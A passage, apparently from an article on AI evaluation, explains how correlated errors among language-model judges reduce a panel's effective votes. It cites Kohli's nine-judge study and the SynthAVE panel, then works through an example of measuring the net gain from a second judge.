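Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

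Other panels show similar losses. The ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth about 3.5 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels e-commerce data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed every individual judge, whereas Kohli's best single judge matched or beat Kohli's panel. The number of effective votes therefore doesn't determine whether a panel will beat its best judge.

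A team can measure this on its labelled replies by counting how many wrong scores the second judge corrects and how many correct scores it changes to wrong ones. Suppose the first judge defers 100 over-alerting scores, of which 40 are wrong. If the second judge corrects 10 of the 40 but gets 6 of the other 60 wrong, the net gain is 4 correct scores for 100 extra calls. The 30 errors it fails to correct would need a person, or a judge that makes different mistakes.
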